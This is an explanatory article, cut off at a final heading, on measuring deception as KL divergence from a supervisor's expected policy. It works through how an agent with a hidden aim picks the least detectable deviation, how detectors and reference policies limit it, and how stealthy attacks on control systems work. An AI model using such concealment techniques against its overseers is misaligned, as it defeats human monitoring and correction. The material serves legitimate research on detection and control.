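# Measuring deception as statistical distance from expected behavior, and where the measure fails

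## How can deception be measured as a statistical distance?

In control theory, statistics and artificial intelligence, researchers measure how well an agent hides a deviation by comparing the probability distribution of its actual behavior with the distribution an observer expects. The farther apart the two distributions are, the fewer observations the observer may need to detect the deviation. Researchers usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a quantity from information theory, and justify the choice with the theory of statistical tests. Researchers in plan recognition, who study how to infer an agent's goal from its actions, instead use the probability an observer assigns to each possible goal.

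### An agent, a supervisor and a hidden aim

Patil, Karabag and colleagues (2023) give an everyday example in *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach*. A supervisor hires a drone operator to survey an area and wants the drone to fly fast so that the survey is efficient. The operator would rather use a battery-saving mode that prolongs the drone's life, but does not want to lose the contract. The operator therefore has a reason to deviate from the supervisor's order and a reason to hide the deviation. The operator can deceive the supervisor without telling a lie, by flying one way while the supervisor goes on believing the drone is flying another way.

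*Deception in Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) describes the general problem using a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting under uncertainty. The process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a probability P(s, a, q) that taking action a in state s leads to state q. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states the agent passes through, together with its actions where they are visible. Because both the policy and the environment may involve chance, the same policy can produce different trajectories, so each policy determines a probability distribution over trajectories.

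The supervisor gives the agent a reference policy and expects the agent to follow it. The agent has its own task, to reach some set of states with at least a certain probability, and may follow a different policy to do so. Both parties know the environment. In the model of Karabag and colleagues, the supervisor sees the states but not the agent's actions.

Randomness can help an agent hide deviations from the reference policy. If every action has one fixed result and the reference policy never randomizes, the supervisor knows in advance which trajectory should appear, and any visible departure from it proves that the agent deviated. As Patil and colleagues remark, an agent in a deterministic environment can hope to hide a deviation only if the reference policy is random.

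### KL divergence and total variation distance

Let P(x) be the probability of trajectory x under the agent's policy and Q(x) its probability under the reference policy. The likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x) is then the factor by which the observation of x favors the hypothesis "the agent deviated in this way" over the hypothesis "the agent followed the reference policy". KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, taken over trajectories that the agent's policy generates:

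KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x)/Q(x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e, about 2.7 to 1. When P and Q are distributions over whole trajectories, the result is the trajectory divergence between the two policies. It is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

KL divergence differs from an ordinary distance in two ways. First, it is asymmetric, meaning that KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, so the order of the arguments matters. Here the agent's distribution comes first because the agent's own policy generates the data. Second, KL divergence can be infinite, which happens if the agent has any chance of producing a trajectory that has zero probability under the reference policy. An observer who sees such a trajectory once can be certain that the agent is not following the reference policy.

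Detection can still be slow when the divergence is infinite. If the seemingly impossible trajectory occurs once in a million runs, the supervisor will wait a million runs for it on average.

Total variation distance, a second common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1, but it is a poor guide to how fast evidence builds up. Suppose a deviation raises the probability of some event by 0.1 and changes nothing else. The total variation distance is then 0.1 whether the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0 to 0.1. The corresponding KL divergences are 0.020, 0.044 and infinity. The increase is hard to notice when the event already happens half the time, but if the event should never happen, a single occurrence is enough to reveal the deviation.

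### A four-state example

Karabag and colleagues illustrate the measure with a process small enough to work by hand. The agent starts in state s0, makes one move, and then stays where it lands. States s1 and s2 are harmless. The agent's hidden task requires it to reach state s3, called the forbidden state here. The agent can choose among three actions. The safe action always leads to a harmless state, and the direct action always leads to the forbidden state. The gamble leads to the forbidden state with probability 0.1 and to the two harmless states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1.

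Suppose the reference policy always takes the gamble. A loyal agent then ends up in the forbidden state with probability 0.1, by bad luck. The deviating agent wants to end up there with probability at least 0.2.

The crude solution is to take the direct action every time. The forbidden state then has probability 1 where the supervisor expects 0.1, and the divergence is log(1/0.1) = log 10, or 2.30 nats. This overshoots the agent's task by a wide margin, and the agent pays for the excess in visibility. The better solution is to take the gamble most of the time and the direct action now and then. If q is the share of runs with the direct action, the forbidden state has probability 0.1 + 0.9q, and setting this equal to 0.2 gives q = 1/9, about 11%. The harmless states keep their proportions and shrink from a combined 0.9 to 0.8. The divergence is

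0.2 · log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.9) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044 nats,

some fifty times less than the crude solution. No policy that meets the agent's target does better. Any such policy must put at least 0.2 on the forbidden state, and bringing in the safe action would only disturb the balance between the two harmless states and give the supervisor something more to notice.

The table applies the same formula to more ambitious targets. The last column gives the minimum number of runs, on average, that a supervisor needs to gather evidence of 100 to 1 against the agent.

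| Probability of the forbidden state | Share of direct actions | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation distance | Runs for 100-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (reference) | 0% | 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.044 | 0.1 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.154 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.511 | 0.4 | 9 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.303 | 0.9 | 2 |

Doubling the excess over the reference level, from 0.1 to 0.2, multiplies the divergence by about three and a half. This is an instance of a general result that Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) prove in *Information Theory*. When someone mixes a small share of a second distribution into a first, the divergence from the first usually grows with the square of that share. A small deviation therefore adds very little divergence, which is why an agent with a modest aim can hide much better than one that deviates completely.

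The example also shows that the divergence is asymmetric. Swapping its arguments lowers the mixed policy's divergence from 0.044 to 0.037. It raises the crude policy's from 2.30 to infinity, because a loyal agent usually lands in states that the crude policy never reaches.

The agent's divergence depends on which reference policy the supervisor picks. Suppose the supervisor's task is to reach a harmless state with probability at least 0.9, and the agent only needs to reach the forbidden state with probability 0.1. The gamble satisfies both, so if the supervisor prescribes it, the agent can follow the reference policy with zero divergence. If the supervisor prescribes the safe action instead, the forbidden state has probability zero under the reference policy, and any agent policy that might reach it has infinite divergence. In larger problems neither party can find its best policy by inspection,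 so Karabag and colleagues compute the agent's by convex optimization.

### Why KL divergence

The main argument for KL divergence starts from the supervisor's best test. The supervisor has to choose between two hypotheses, that the agent followed the reference policy and that the agent followed some specific other policy. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best rule for such a choice compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. For any rate of false alarms that the supervisor will accept, no other test catches the deviating agent more often. (If several outcomes sit exactly at the threshold, the best test may have to randomize among them.)

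A supervisor who applies this rule keeps a score, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and raises the alarm when the score passes a constant c. In the four-state example with the mixed policy, a run that ends in the forbidden state adds log 2, or 0.693, to the score, and a run that ends in a harmless state subtracts 0.118. An agent trying to escape detection needs a low score, but it does not control which trajectory chance will produce, so, as Patil and colleagues put the problem, it can only aim for a low score on average. The average score under the agent's own policy is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044. This is again the KL divergence, which is defined as this average.

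In one of two arguments they add from information theory, Karabag and colleagues interpret KL divergence as the extra information needed to encode the agent's trajectories with a code designed for the reference policy. A low value means that the reference policy explains the agent's behavior well. They connect this with plausible deniability, where a misleading act works if the other party can explain what happened without assuming bad faith.

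Their other argument uses Sanov's theorem, a result about rare events. A loyal agent that makes n runs could, by bad luck alone, reach the forbidden state in at least a fifth of them. The probability of this falls off roughly as exp(−n · KL), where KL is the divergence of the least detectable policy that reaches the forbidden state with probability 0.2. For a hundred runs of the example, this expression gives an upper bound of about 0.012; the exact probability is 0.002. When such bad luck does occur, the outcomes most likely look like those of the least detectable policy. A deviating agent that minimizes KL divergence therefore imitates a loyal agent having the most probable kind of bad luck that would serve the deviating agent's purpose.

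Patil and colleagues call KL divergence a proxy for the chance of being caught. Whether a particular supervisor raises the alarm depends on the threshold and on the whole distribution of the score, and KL divergence gives only the average. The test also assumes a supervisor who knows exactly which deviation to look for. Few do, so the results describe the hardest supervisor to deceive, and a deviation that is safe from that supervisor is also safe from weaker ones.

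### Limits on what a detector can achieve

A supervisor can mistakenly accuse a loyal agent (a false positive) or clear a deviating one (a false negative). The rates of these two errors sum to 0 for a perfect detector and to 1 for a worthless one, such as a supervisor who never raises the alarm (rates of 0 and 1) or who tosses a coin (one half each). Polyanskiy and Wu show that the smallest sum any detector can reach is 1 minus the total variation distance. For a single run of the example with the mixed policy, this is 0.9. The best detector raises the alarm whenever the run ends in the forbidden state. It wrongly accuses a loyal agent 10% of the time and misses the deviating agent 80% of the time.

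With more runs the exact calculation soon becomes laborious, because total variation distance does not follow any simple rule when observations accumulate. KL divergence does. For independent runs it adds up, so that n runs have n times the divergence of one. Two inequalities make it possible to use this convenience and still say something about errors. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, compares them:

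Pinsker's inequality: TV ≤ √(KL/2)

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality: TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

Each inequality gives an upper bound on the total variation distance and therefore a lower bound on the sum of the error rates. Patil and colleagues use a looser, simpler form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, in which the two error rates sum to at least ½ · exp(−KL), whatever test the supervisor applies.

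Ten runs of the example have a total divergence of 0.444 nats. For the sum of the error rates, the simple form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a floor of 0.32, the sharper form gives 0.40, and Pinsker's inequality gives 0.53. The best detector for ten runs raises the alarm if at least two of them end in the forbidden state. It accuses a loyal agent with probability 0.26 and misses a deviating one with probability 0.38, so the errors sum to 0.64, which is higher than all three floors. Even a supervisor with perfect knowledge of both policies therefore does rather badly after ten runs.

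Which inequality is more useful depends on how much divergence has accumulated. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, puts the crossover at 1.594 nats. Below that, which in the example means the first 35 runs, Pinsker's inequality is tighter. Beyond 2 nats, or 45 runs, its upper bound on total variation distance exceeds 1, the maximum possible value, and Canonne calls it "totally and utterly useless" there. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality never becomes vacuous, but it can also be loose. After a hundred runs it guarantees only that the error rates sum to at least 0.006, while the best detector's sum is about 0.15.

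A small KL divergence proves that detection is hard, because the lower bound on error holds for every possible test. But detection can also be hard when the divergence is large. The deviation that appears once in a million runs has infinite divergence, yet a supervisor will almost certainly miss it over ten runs.

### How evidence accumulates over repeated runs

If the supervisor can keep watching, KL divergence has a more exact meaning, given by Stein's lemma. Suppose the supervisor fixes the miss rate, the share of deviating agents that go undetected, at say 5%. The lowest attainable false-alarm rate then shrinks exponentially as the number of independent runs grows, and the exponent per run is KL(agent‖reference). If the supervisor instead fixes the false-alarm rate and minimizes the miss rate, the exponent is KL(reference‖agent). In the example, the two exponents are 0.044 and 0.037,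 so once the number of runs is large, cutting false alarms by a factor of a hundred takes roughly 104 more runs, and cutting misses by the same factor takes roughly 126.

Stein's lemma assumes that the supervisor decides in advance how many runs to watch. Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test drops that assumption. The supervisor updates the likelihood ratio after every run and stops as soon as the ratio is decisive. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that the two-sided version, which can stop in favor of either hypothesis, needs fewer runs on average than any other test with the same error rates. The one-sided version is enough to catch a deviation. In it, the supervisor accuses the agent if the ratio reaches 1/α and otherwise keeps watching. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) set out its two main properties in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*. By Ville's inequality, the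 probability of ever accusing a loyal agent is at most α, even if the supervisor watches forever. Against a deviating agent, any test with that guarantee needs at least log(1/α)/KL runs on average before it stops.

For α = 0.01, the ratio has to reach 100 to 1, and log(100) is 4.6. Each run of the example adds 0.044 to the score on average, so the supervisor needs about 104 runs. The actual average is slightly higher because the last run usually carries the score past the threshold, but no run adds more than 0.693, so the average stays below 120.

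Polyanskiy and Wu describe the score as a random walk with drift. The score drifts upward by 0.044 per run when the agent deviates and downward by 0.037 when it is loyal. The standard deviation per run is 0.32, about seven times the upward drift, so for the first few dozen runs it is hard to tell which way the score is heading. But the drift grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the drift eventually exceeds the noise.

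The main weakness of a small but steady deviation is that evidence of it accumulates. A policy with a divergence of only 0.001 nats per run is almost undetectable in any single run, but the total reaches a full nat after a thousand runs, and about 4,600 runs are enough on average to give evidence of 100 to 1. Divergence also accumulates across the steps of a single long trajectory. The trajectory divergence is the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, averaged over the situations that the agent's policy leads it into, so a slight bias in every decision can become easy to detect over the whole trajectory.

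Evidence of 100 to 1 can still leave guilt unlikely, because it multiplies the supervisor's prior odds. If only one agent in a thousand deviates in this way, a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the probability of guilt from 0.1% to about 9%.

The figure of 104 runs also assumes that the supervisor knows exactly how a loyal agent behaves. Agrawal and colleagues treat the more realistic case where loyal behavior could follow any of a set of distributions. They then use the smallest divergence between the agent's distribution and any member of the set. Suppose the supervisor is sure only that a loyal agent's gamble ends in the forbidden state no more than 15% of the time. The agent's 20% is now compared with 15% instead of 10%, so the divergence falls from 0.044 to 0.009 nats and the average number of runs rises to at least 510, about five times as many. If the supervisor allowed for any rate up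 to 20%, the divergence would be zero and no number of runs would distinguish the agent from a loyal one.

Their results also presuppose independent runs from one unchanging distribution. An agent that changes its policy from run to run falls outside them.

### What the supervisor can see

All the numbers so far depend on what the supervisor observes. By the data-processing inequality, no transformation of the observations can raise the KL divergence. If the supervisor sees only a summary of the trajectory, or a blurred or partial version of it, the two policies are at least as hard to tell apart as they would be from the full trajectory.

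In the example, a supervisor who learns only whether a run ended in the forbidden state loses no evidence, because the mixed policy leaves the relative proportions of the harmless states unchanged. A supervisor might instead recognize only the most common outcome, the harmless state with probability 0.8, and be unable to tell the other harmless state from the forbidden one. The divergence then drops to 0.022 nats, and the minimum average number of runs needed for 100-to-1 evidence rises from 104 to 205.

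Finer observation can have a far larger effect in the other direction. The supervisor in this model does not see actions. If it did, the divergence of the mixed policy would jump from 0.044 nats to infinity, because a loyal agent never takes the direct action. The deviating agent takes that action in one run out of nine, so the supervisor would need nine runs on average to expose it, with no risk of a false accusation. The divergence therefore depends on both the agent's policy and what the supervisor can observe.

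An alarm summarizes the observations as a yes or a no, so the inequality applies to it too. Polyanskiy and Wu use this to limit which combinations of error rates a test can achieve. If the supervisor in the ten-run example accepts a 5% false alarm rate, the inequality implies that the chance of catching the deviating agent is at most 35%. The best possible test catches it 25% of the time.

These results don't depend on why the agent behaves as it does. The likelihood ratio compares two distributions over trajectories, so anything that produces the second distribution gets the same score. If a worn part sends a machine with no hidden aim into the forbidden state 20% of the time, the supervisor's test cannot distinguish it from a machine that behaves the same way because of a hidden aim. An agent that wants to reach the forbidden state with probability 0.1 has a divergence of zero, despite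 its hidden aim, if the reference policy already leads there with probability 0.1.

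## How can an agent pursue its own task under a supervisor's expected policy?

If the reference policy does not already serve the agent's aim, the agent has to deviate from it, and every deviation makes detection easier. Karabag and colleagues look for the deviation that shows least. The agent needs to reach a set of target states with probability at least ν. Among all policies that do so, it picks the one with the smallest trajectory divergence from the reference policy:

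minimize KL(agent's trajectories ‖ reference trajectories)
subject to P(the agent reaches its target) ≥ ν

The four-state example was an instance of this problem with a single decision. In a larger environment, an early decision affects which situations the agent faces later, and the agent can concentrate its deviation in a few steps or spread it over many. There are far too many policies to compare one by one, but the problem's structure lets an ordinary solver find the best one.

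### Where the agent should follow the reference policy

In many states the agent has no reason to deviate. Once it reaches its target, its task is complete and further deviation would only add divergence.

The agent should also follow the reference policy once it enters a set of states that contains no target state and that the reference policy never leaves. Leaving such a set has zero probability under the reference policy, so an agent that might leave has infinite divergence. An agent that stays can no longer reach its target, so it gains nothing by behaving differently.

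The remaining states are those that a loyal agent visits but eventually leaves for good, and the deviating agent must leave them too. If it keeps returning to such a state, the supervisor sees behavior that becomes less and less plausible under the reference policy. Karabag and colleagues prove that the divergence grows without limit as the expected number of visits grows, so the best policy visits each of these states a finite number of times on average.

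Sometimes no policy achieves the agent's aim with finite divergence. One can check this by deleting every action that could cause a transition that has zero probability under the reference policy, then testing whether the agent can still reach its target with probability ν.

### Why the problem is convex

The supervisor sees only states, and the trajectory divergence adds up over the steps. Each step therefore contributes the divergence between the next-state distribution produced by the agent's mix of actions and the one produced by the reference policy. To get the total, multiply this divergence at each state by the expected number of visits to that state, then sum over all states.

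This total is hard to minimize over the agent's action probabilities. The expected number of visits to a distant state depends on products of the probabilities of the actions that lead there, and a function built from such products can have many local minima.

Karabag and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run. The constraints are then linear. No occupancy is negative. The expected number of visits to a state equals the expected number of arrivals from other states and from itself, plus one if the run starts there. The expected number of arrivals in the target states is at least ν. (The model ends the task on arrival, so each run counts at most once.)

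Let x(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, y(s, q) the expected number of moves from s to q, and r(s, q) the probability of that move under the reference policy. The trajectory divergence is

KL = Σ y(s, q) · log [ y(s, q) / (x(s) · r(s, q)) ]

Each term has the form u · log(u/v), which is convex in u and v together, and both y(s, q) and x(s) are linear in the occupancies, so the sum is convex. Under linear constraints, every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a solver that keeps reducing the sum reaches the best policy. Dividing x(s, a) by x(s) then gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

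The result is a stationary policy, whose action probabilities in each state don't depend on the time or on what happened before. Karabag and colleagues prove that an agent cannot hide better by varying these probabilities over time or with its history. Suppose a state has one action that leads back to it and another that leads out. An agent that always takes the action back on its first visit and the action out on its second has the same occupancies as one that picks each action with probability one half on every visit, and both reach the target equally often. Since KL divergence is convex, averaging the agent's action probabilities over its visits never raises the divergence and usually lowers it.

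The theorem requires a stationary reference policy. If the reference policy changed over time, the agent would also have to track time, which would multiply the number of variables. A task with several stages, such as visiting one place and then another, fits the same framework if the state also records how much of the task is complete.

### What concealment costs on a grid

In the main experiment, the agent starts in the top-left corner of a 20×20 grid. At each step it chooses to move up, down, left or right, and it goes that way with probability 0.7 and slips in another direction otherwise. The reference policy takes it to one of the green states as quickly as possible, while the agent's own task is to reach a red state with probability 0.3. An agent that follows the reference policy reaches the red state about once in 10,000 runs.

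The best policy raises this probability to 0.3 at a divergence of 2.662 nats. The agent first heads for the left border. Since any move can slip sideways, the supervisor might attribute this drift to chance. The reference policy leads downward along that border, toward the red state, so the agent can then follow it for a long way without adding any divergence. It deviates again only when it is close to the red state. If it ends up near the green states instead, it stops trying to reach the red one, because deviating there would add a lot of divergence.

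Karabag and colleagues acknowledge that this agent is still easy to catch. The reference policy follows an almost fixed path, and a single arrival in the red state is 3,000 times as likely under the agent's policy as under the reference. They therefore repeat the experiment with a looser reference policy, under which a loyal agent reaches the red state once in 1,000 runs, and the divergence falls to 1.462 nats.

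*Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019), an earlier conference version of the work, reported different numbers because the supervisor's task there required the agent to visit a yellow state before going on to the green one. The table gives both sets of results. Its last column applies the previous section's bound for sequential tests, for a supervisor who knows both policies.

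| Version and reference policy | Probability of red state, loyal agent | Probability of red state, deviating agent | KL divergence (nats) | Minimum average runs for 100-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, strict | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 2.662 | 1.7 |
| 2021, looser | 0.001 | 0.3 | 1.462 | 3.1 |
| 2019, strict | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 2.975 | 1.5 |
| 2019, looser | 0.007 | 0.3 | 0.899 | 5.1 |

The looser reference policies make the agent harder to detect, but its risk of being caught is still high. An agent that makes a very rare event common can be detected within a handful of runs, however well it plans.

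### Comparison with L1 and L2 distances

Karabag and colleagues also test two other ways to keep the agent close to the reference policy, both of which compare occupancy measures. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' occupancies, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Like total variation distance, neither adjusts for how rare the affected states are under the reference policy.

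One of the two test environments is a map of northeastern San Francisco, with intersections as states and roads as actions. The reference policy imitates the average driver, based on traffic data from Google Maps. The agent's task is to patrol the intersection with the most crimes without standing out from the traffic. An average driver passes this intersection with probability 0.28, and the agent must do so with probability at least 0.9. The other environment is a randomly generated process with 21 states, where the agent must raise the probability of completing its task from 0.30 to 0.9.

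For each environment they computed three policies, one for each distance, and simulated each policy 100 times with 100 independent runs per simulation. The L1 and L2 policies produced trajectories that were more probable under the reference policy than those of the KL policy. This doesn't necessarily make them better disguises, because a highly probable trajectory can still be suspicious. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would doubt that the coin lands heads only 60% of the time. A supervisor should expect a typical mixture of probable and less probable trajectories.

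By Sanov's theorem, loyal agents that reach the target unusually often by luck should produce much the same mixture of runs as the KL policy. Karabag and colleagues tested this by combining successful and unsuccessful runs of a loyal agent so that about 90% reached the target. The probabilities of these runs under the reference policy were close to those of the KL policy's runs and further from those of the L1 and L2 policies' runs. The KL policy also had the lowest log-likelihood ratios in both environments, so a supervisor using the likelihood-ratio test would be least likely to detect it.

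The experiment shows which of the three policies is hardest to detect, but none is well hidden. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence is at least what a supervisor would compute from recording only whether each run reached the target. If the probability of reaching it rises from 0.28 to 0.9, this lower bound is 0.85 nats per run, or 85 nats over a simulation of 100 runs. A supervisor who knew the agent's policy would need only a few runs to detect it.

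### Choosing a reference policy that exposes deviation

The supervisor can try to prevent deception through its choice of reference policy. It looks for a policy that achieves the supervisor's tasks and makes the least detectable deviation as easy to detect as possible. This is a max-min problem because the supervisor maximizes a divergence that the agent will then minimize.

The supervisor's problem is much harder than the agent's. Karabag and colleagues show why with an environment in which the agent makes one move and must reach one of two target states with certainty. Only action C guarantees this, so the agent always takes C.

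| Action | First target state | Second target state | Harmless state | Divergence if this action is the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The supervisor does best by always prescribing A. Always prescribing B is worse, but any small change to it is worse still, and an even mixture of A and B gives only 1.20 nats. A solver that starts near B and improves in small steps will therefore stop at B and miss A. A change of variables like the one that helped the agent cannot help here, because both local optima would remain.

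Karabag and colleagues also prove that the supervisor's problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. They construct environments in which maximizing the divergence amounts to minimizing the product of two linear expressions under linear constraints. Matsui had already proved that a method for minimizing such products could also solve the set partition problem, which asks whether one can select sets from a collection so that every item belongs to exactly one selected set. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring deviations to be visible. A supervisor that only wants a reference policy that achieves its own tasks can find one quickly by linear programming.

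In practice the supervisor has to settle for a local optimum, and Karabag and colleagues offer two methods of searching for one. The first replaces the agent's convex minimization with its dual, an equivalent maximization, which turns the max-min problem into a single maximization. This problem is still not convex, but a general solver can improve a solution step by step. The second, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), breaks the problem into a max-min problem for each state, solves these separately, and then adjusts the answers until they are consistent with each other. The separate problems are much smaller, but there is no proof that the procedure converges.

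The third method replaces the problem with an easier one, a linear program. The supervisor considers only whether a trajectory reaches the agent's target, and picks the reference policy that minimizes the probability of reaching it while still achieving the supervisor's own tasks. If that probability is zero, the reference policy is also optimal for the original problem, because any agent that reaches the target has infinite divergence from it.

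If the probability is not zero, the simplification can lead the supervisor to choose a worse reference policy. In the table, action B leads to a target state with probability 0.30 and action A with probability 0.40, so the linear program selects B. But A is the better reference policy because the agent has to enter the second target state 60% of the time, and a loyal agent under A does so only 8% of the time. As that 8% approaches zero, A's advantage grows without limit. The supervisor therefore does best to choose a policy under which the moves the agent has to make are rare, even if that policy makes reaching a target state more likely overall.

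On a 4×4 grid with the same slippery movement as before, the simplification did not reduce the divergence. The agent's task was to reach one of the red states with probability 0.3. After a few tens of iterations, ADMM found a reference policy that avoided the red states and forced the agent to diverge from it by about 0.150 nats. The linear program's policy also gave 0.150 nats.

### Strict and permissive reference policies

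The grid experiments suggest that deviations are easier to detect under a strict reference policy than under a permissive one. Karabag and colleagues make this precise in a variant of the model where the supervisor forbids certain actions in each state and does not care how the agent chooses among the rest. They measure the agent's divergence from the permitted policy closest to its behavior. Permitting another action adds policies to the permitted set, so it can lower this divergence but never raise it. With an upper limit on the expected number of visits, the agent's optimization problem is still convex.

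The most permissive reference policy makes every possible trajectory equally likely. The agent's best policy is then the most random one that still reaches the target often enough.

A supervisor cannot always be strict, however. Patil and colleagues mention several reasons to randomize a reference policy, including exploration and robustness against parts of the environment that the model leaves out. Randomness in the environment can also hide an agent's deviations, whatever reference policy the supervisor chooses. On the 4×4 grid, a divergence of 0.150 nats is only possible if a loyal agent reaches a red state in at least about 10% of runs. Such accidents are common because the grid is small and three moves in ten go astray. At that divergence, the supervisor would need at least 31 runs on average to gather 100-to-1 evidence against the agent. To expose the agent sooner, the supervisor would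 have to make movement more reliable or observe the agent's actions.

A strict reference policy also depends on an accurate model. If the supervisor underestimates how often moves slip, a loyal agent will produce transitions that seem nearly impossible under that policy, and the supervisor may wrongly accuse it.

### Assumptions and extensions

All these results assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the reference policy, and that the reference policy stays fixed. The results on designing a reference policy against deception also assume that the supervisor knows which states the agent wants to reach; Karabag and colleagues leave the case where the supervisor has to learn this to future work. An agent with a mistaken model may compute a policy that is much easier to detect than it expects. The divergence is infinite if the agent relies on a transition that it wrongly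 believes is possible under the reference policy.

The method also relies on a finite list of states. Positions and speeds vary continuously, and dividing them into small cells soon produces more states than a computer can handle. Patil and colleagues treat the continuous case. Their supervisor sees actions as well as states, and their agent has a cost C(x) for each trajectory x in place of a target. The agent minimizes

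expected cost + λ · KL(agent‖reference)

The weight λ sets how much extra cost the agent will accept to reduce its divergence by one nat. If the environment itself is deterministic, so that all the randomness comes from the reference policy, the solution has a simple form. The best policy produces each trajectory with probability proportional to

R(x) · exp(−C(x)/λ)

where R(x) is its probability (or density) under the reference policy. The agent behaves like a loyal agent whose more costly trajectories have become exponentially rarer. In a random environment, the same reweighting would require the agent to change the environment's luck as well as its own actions, which it cannot do.

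The formula lets the agent work without a table of states. In a technique called path integral control, the agent simulates the reference policy many times from its current position, weights each simulated trajectory by the exponential factor, and draws its next action from the weighted sample. Patil and colleagues prove that the distribution of the chosen action converges to the optimal one as the number of simulations grows.

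In one example, a vehicle that moves like a unicycle has to cross an area to a goal within 50 steps. The reference policy steers toward the goal with random variations, so that the vehicle also inspects the area on the way. The agent's own task is to avoid the parts under fire. The reference policy avoids them in only 4% of trajectories, while the agent's policy avoids them in 48% with λ = 3, 62% with λ = 2 and 94% with λ = 0.5. The safest policy is also the easiest to detect. A supervisor who recorded only whether each run was safe would gain about 0.9 nats of evidence per run that the agent was not following the reference policy at λ = 3, and 2.8 nats at λ = 0.5.

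In *Exploiting Partial Observability for Optimal Deception*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2023) study how hard the agent's problem is to compute when the supervisor sees only part of what happens. The original problem was easy because the supervisor could see the states, so the evidence in each step depended only on the state the agent was in. A supervisor with incomplete signals has to infer the agent's position from everything it has seen so far, so the evidence in a new signal depends on all the earlier ones. The divergence is then no longer a sum of fixed amounts per visit to each state, and the convex formula in terms of occupancies no longer applies.

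Supervisors may also observe an agent only occasionally. Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with water and air vehicles that an agent can pursue a private objective under such checks while still appearing to comply (*Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*).

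## How much damage can an undetected attacker do to a noisy control system?

Control engineers also use these measures to study outside attackers who tamper with the signals of a machine, such as an aircraft or a power grid. The reference distribution is the distribution of sensor readings in normal operation, and the attackers try to cause as much damage as possible while keeping the readings close to that distribution. The damage they can do depends mainly on which signals they can falsify.

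### Why noise gives an attacker cover

A feedback controller reads the sensors on a machine, which engineers call the plant. It estimates the plant's state, such as its position and speed, and sends commands to the actuators that move it. Process noise, such as gusts of wind, moves the plant in ways the controller did not command, and sensor noise adds error to the readings.

Noise can hide an attack for the same reason that it can hide an agent's deviation from a reference policy. In *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, Khazraei and Pajic (2022) note that an attacker who falsifies sensor readings cannot hide in a system without noise, but that either kind of noise alone can hide the attack.

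Many controllers use a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy readings. The filter predicts each reading, and the innovation is the actual reading minus the prediction. In normal operation with Gaussian noise, the innovations are independent and follow a fixed Gaussian distribution. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) show in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* that an attack can add divergence by changing the distribution of individual innovations or by making later innovations predictable from earlier ones.

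### Two definitions of stealth

An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector is ever more likely to catch it than to raise a false alarm. Using the readings to detect the attack is then no better than guessing at random. An attack is strictly stealthy exactly when the KL divergence between the attacked and normal readings is always zero.

Most attacks leave some evidence, so researchers also define ε-stealthiness, which allows a limited amount. They disagree on what to limit.

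Bai and colleagues limit how fast evidence of an attack can accumulate. In the terms of Stein's lemma, an attack is ε-stealthy if no detector with a limited miss rate can make its false-alarm rate shrink with an exponent above ε per time step. They prove that the long-run divergence per step of such an attack cannot exceed ε. If the readings are ergodic, meaning that averages over one long run match averages over many runs, then any attack within this limit is also ε-stealthy.

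The total divergence can therefore grow without limit. At ε = 0.01 nats per step, a detector that knows the attack needs about 460 steps on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1. If the controller reads its sensors a hundred times a second, that takes less than five seconds.

Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, limit the detector's advantage instead. In their definition, an attack is ε-stealthy if, at every time, no detector's probability of catching it exceeds its probability of a false alarm by more than ε. In other words, the total variation distance between the attacked and the normal readings never exceeds ε, however long the attack lasts. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, it is enough that the total divergence always satisfies

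KL ≤ log(1/(1 − ε²))

For ε = 0.1, this cap is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate then catches the attack at most 15% of the time, even after years of observation. An attack can exceed the cap and still meet the definition, since Pinsker's inequality shows that any divergence up to 0.02 nats is small enough.

An attack at Bai and colleagues' rate of 0.01 nats per step nearly reaches this cap for the whole attack after one step. Their definition ensures only that detection is slow, while under Khazraei and Pajic's definition no detector ever becomes reliable.

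### Attacks on the actuators

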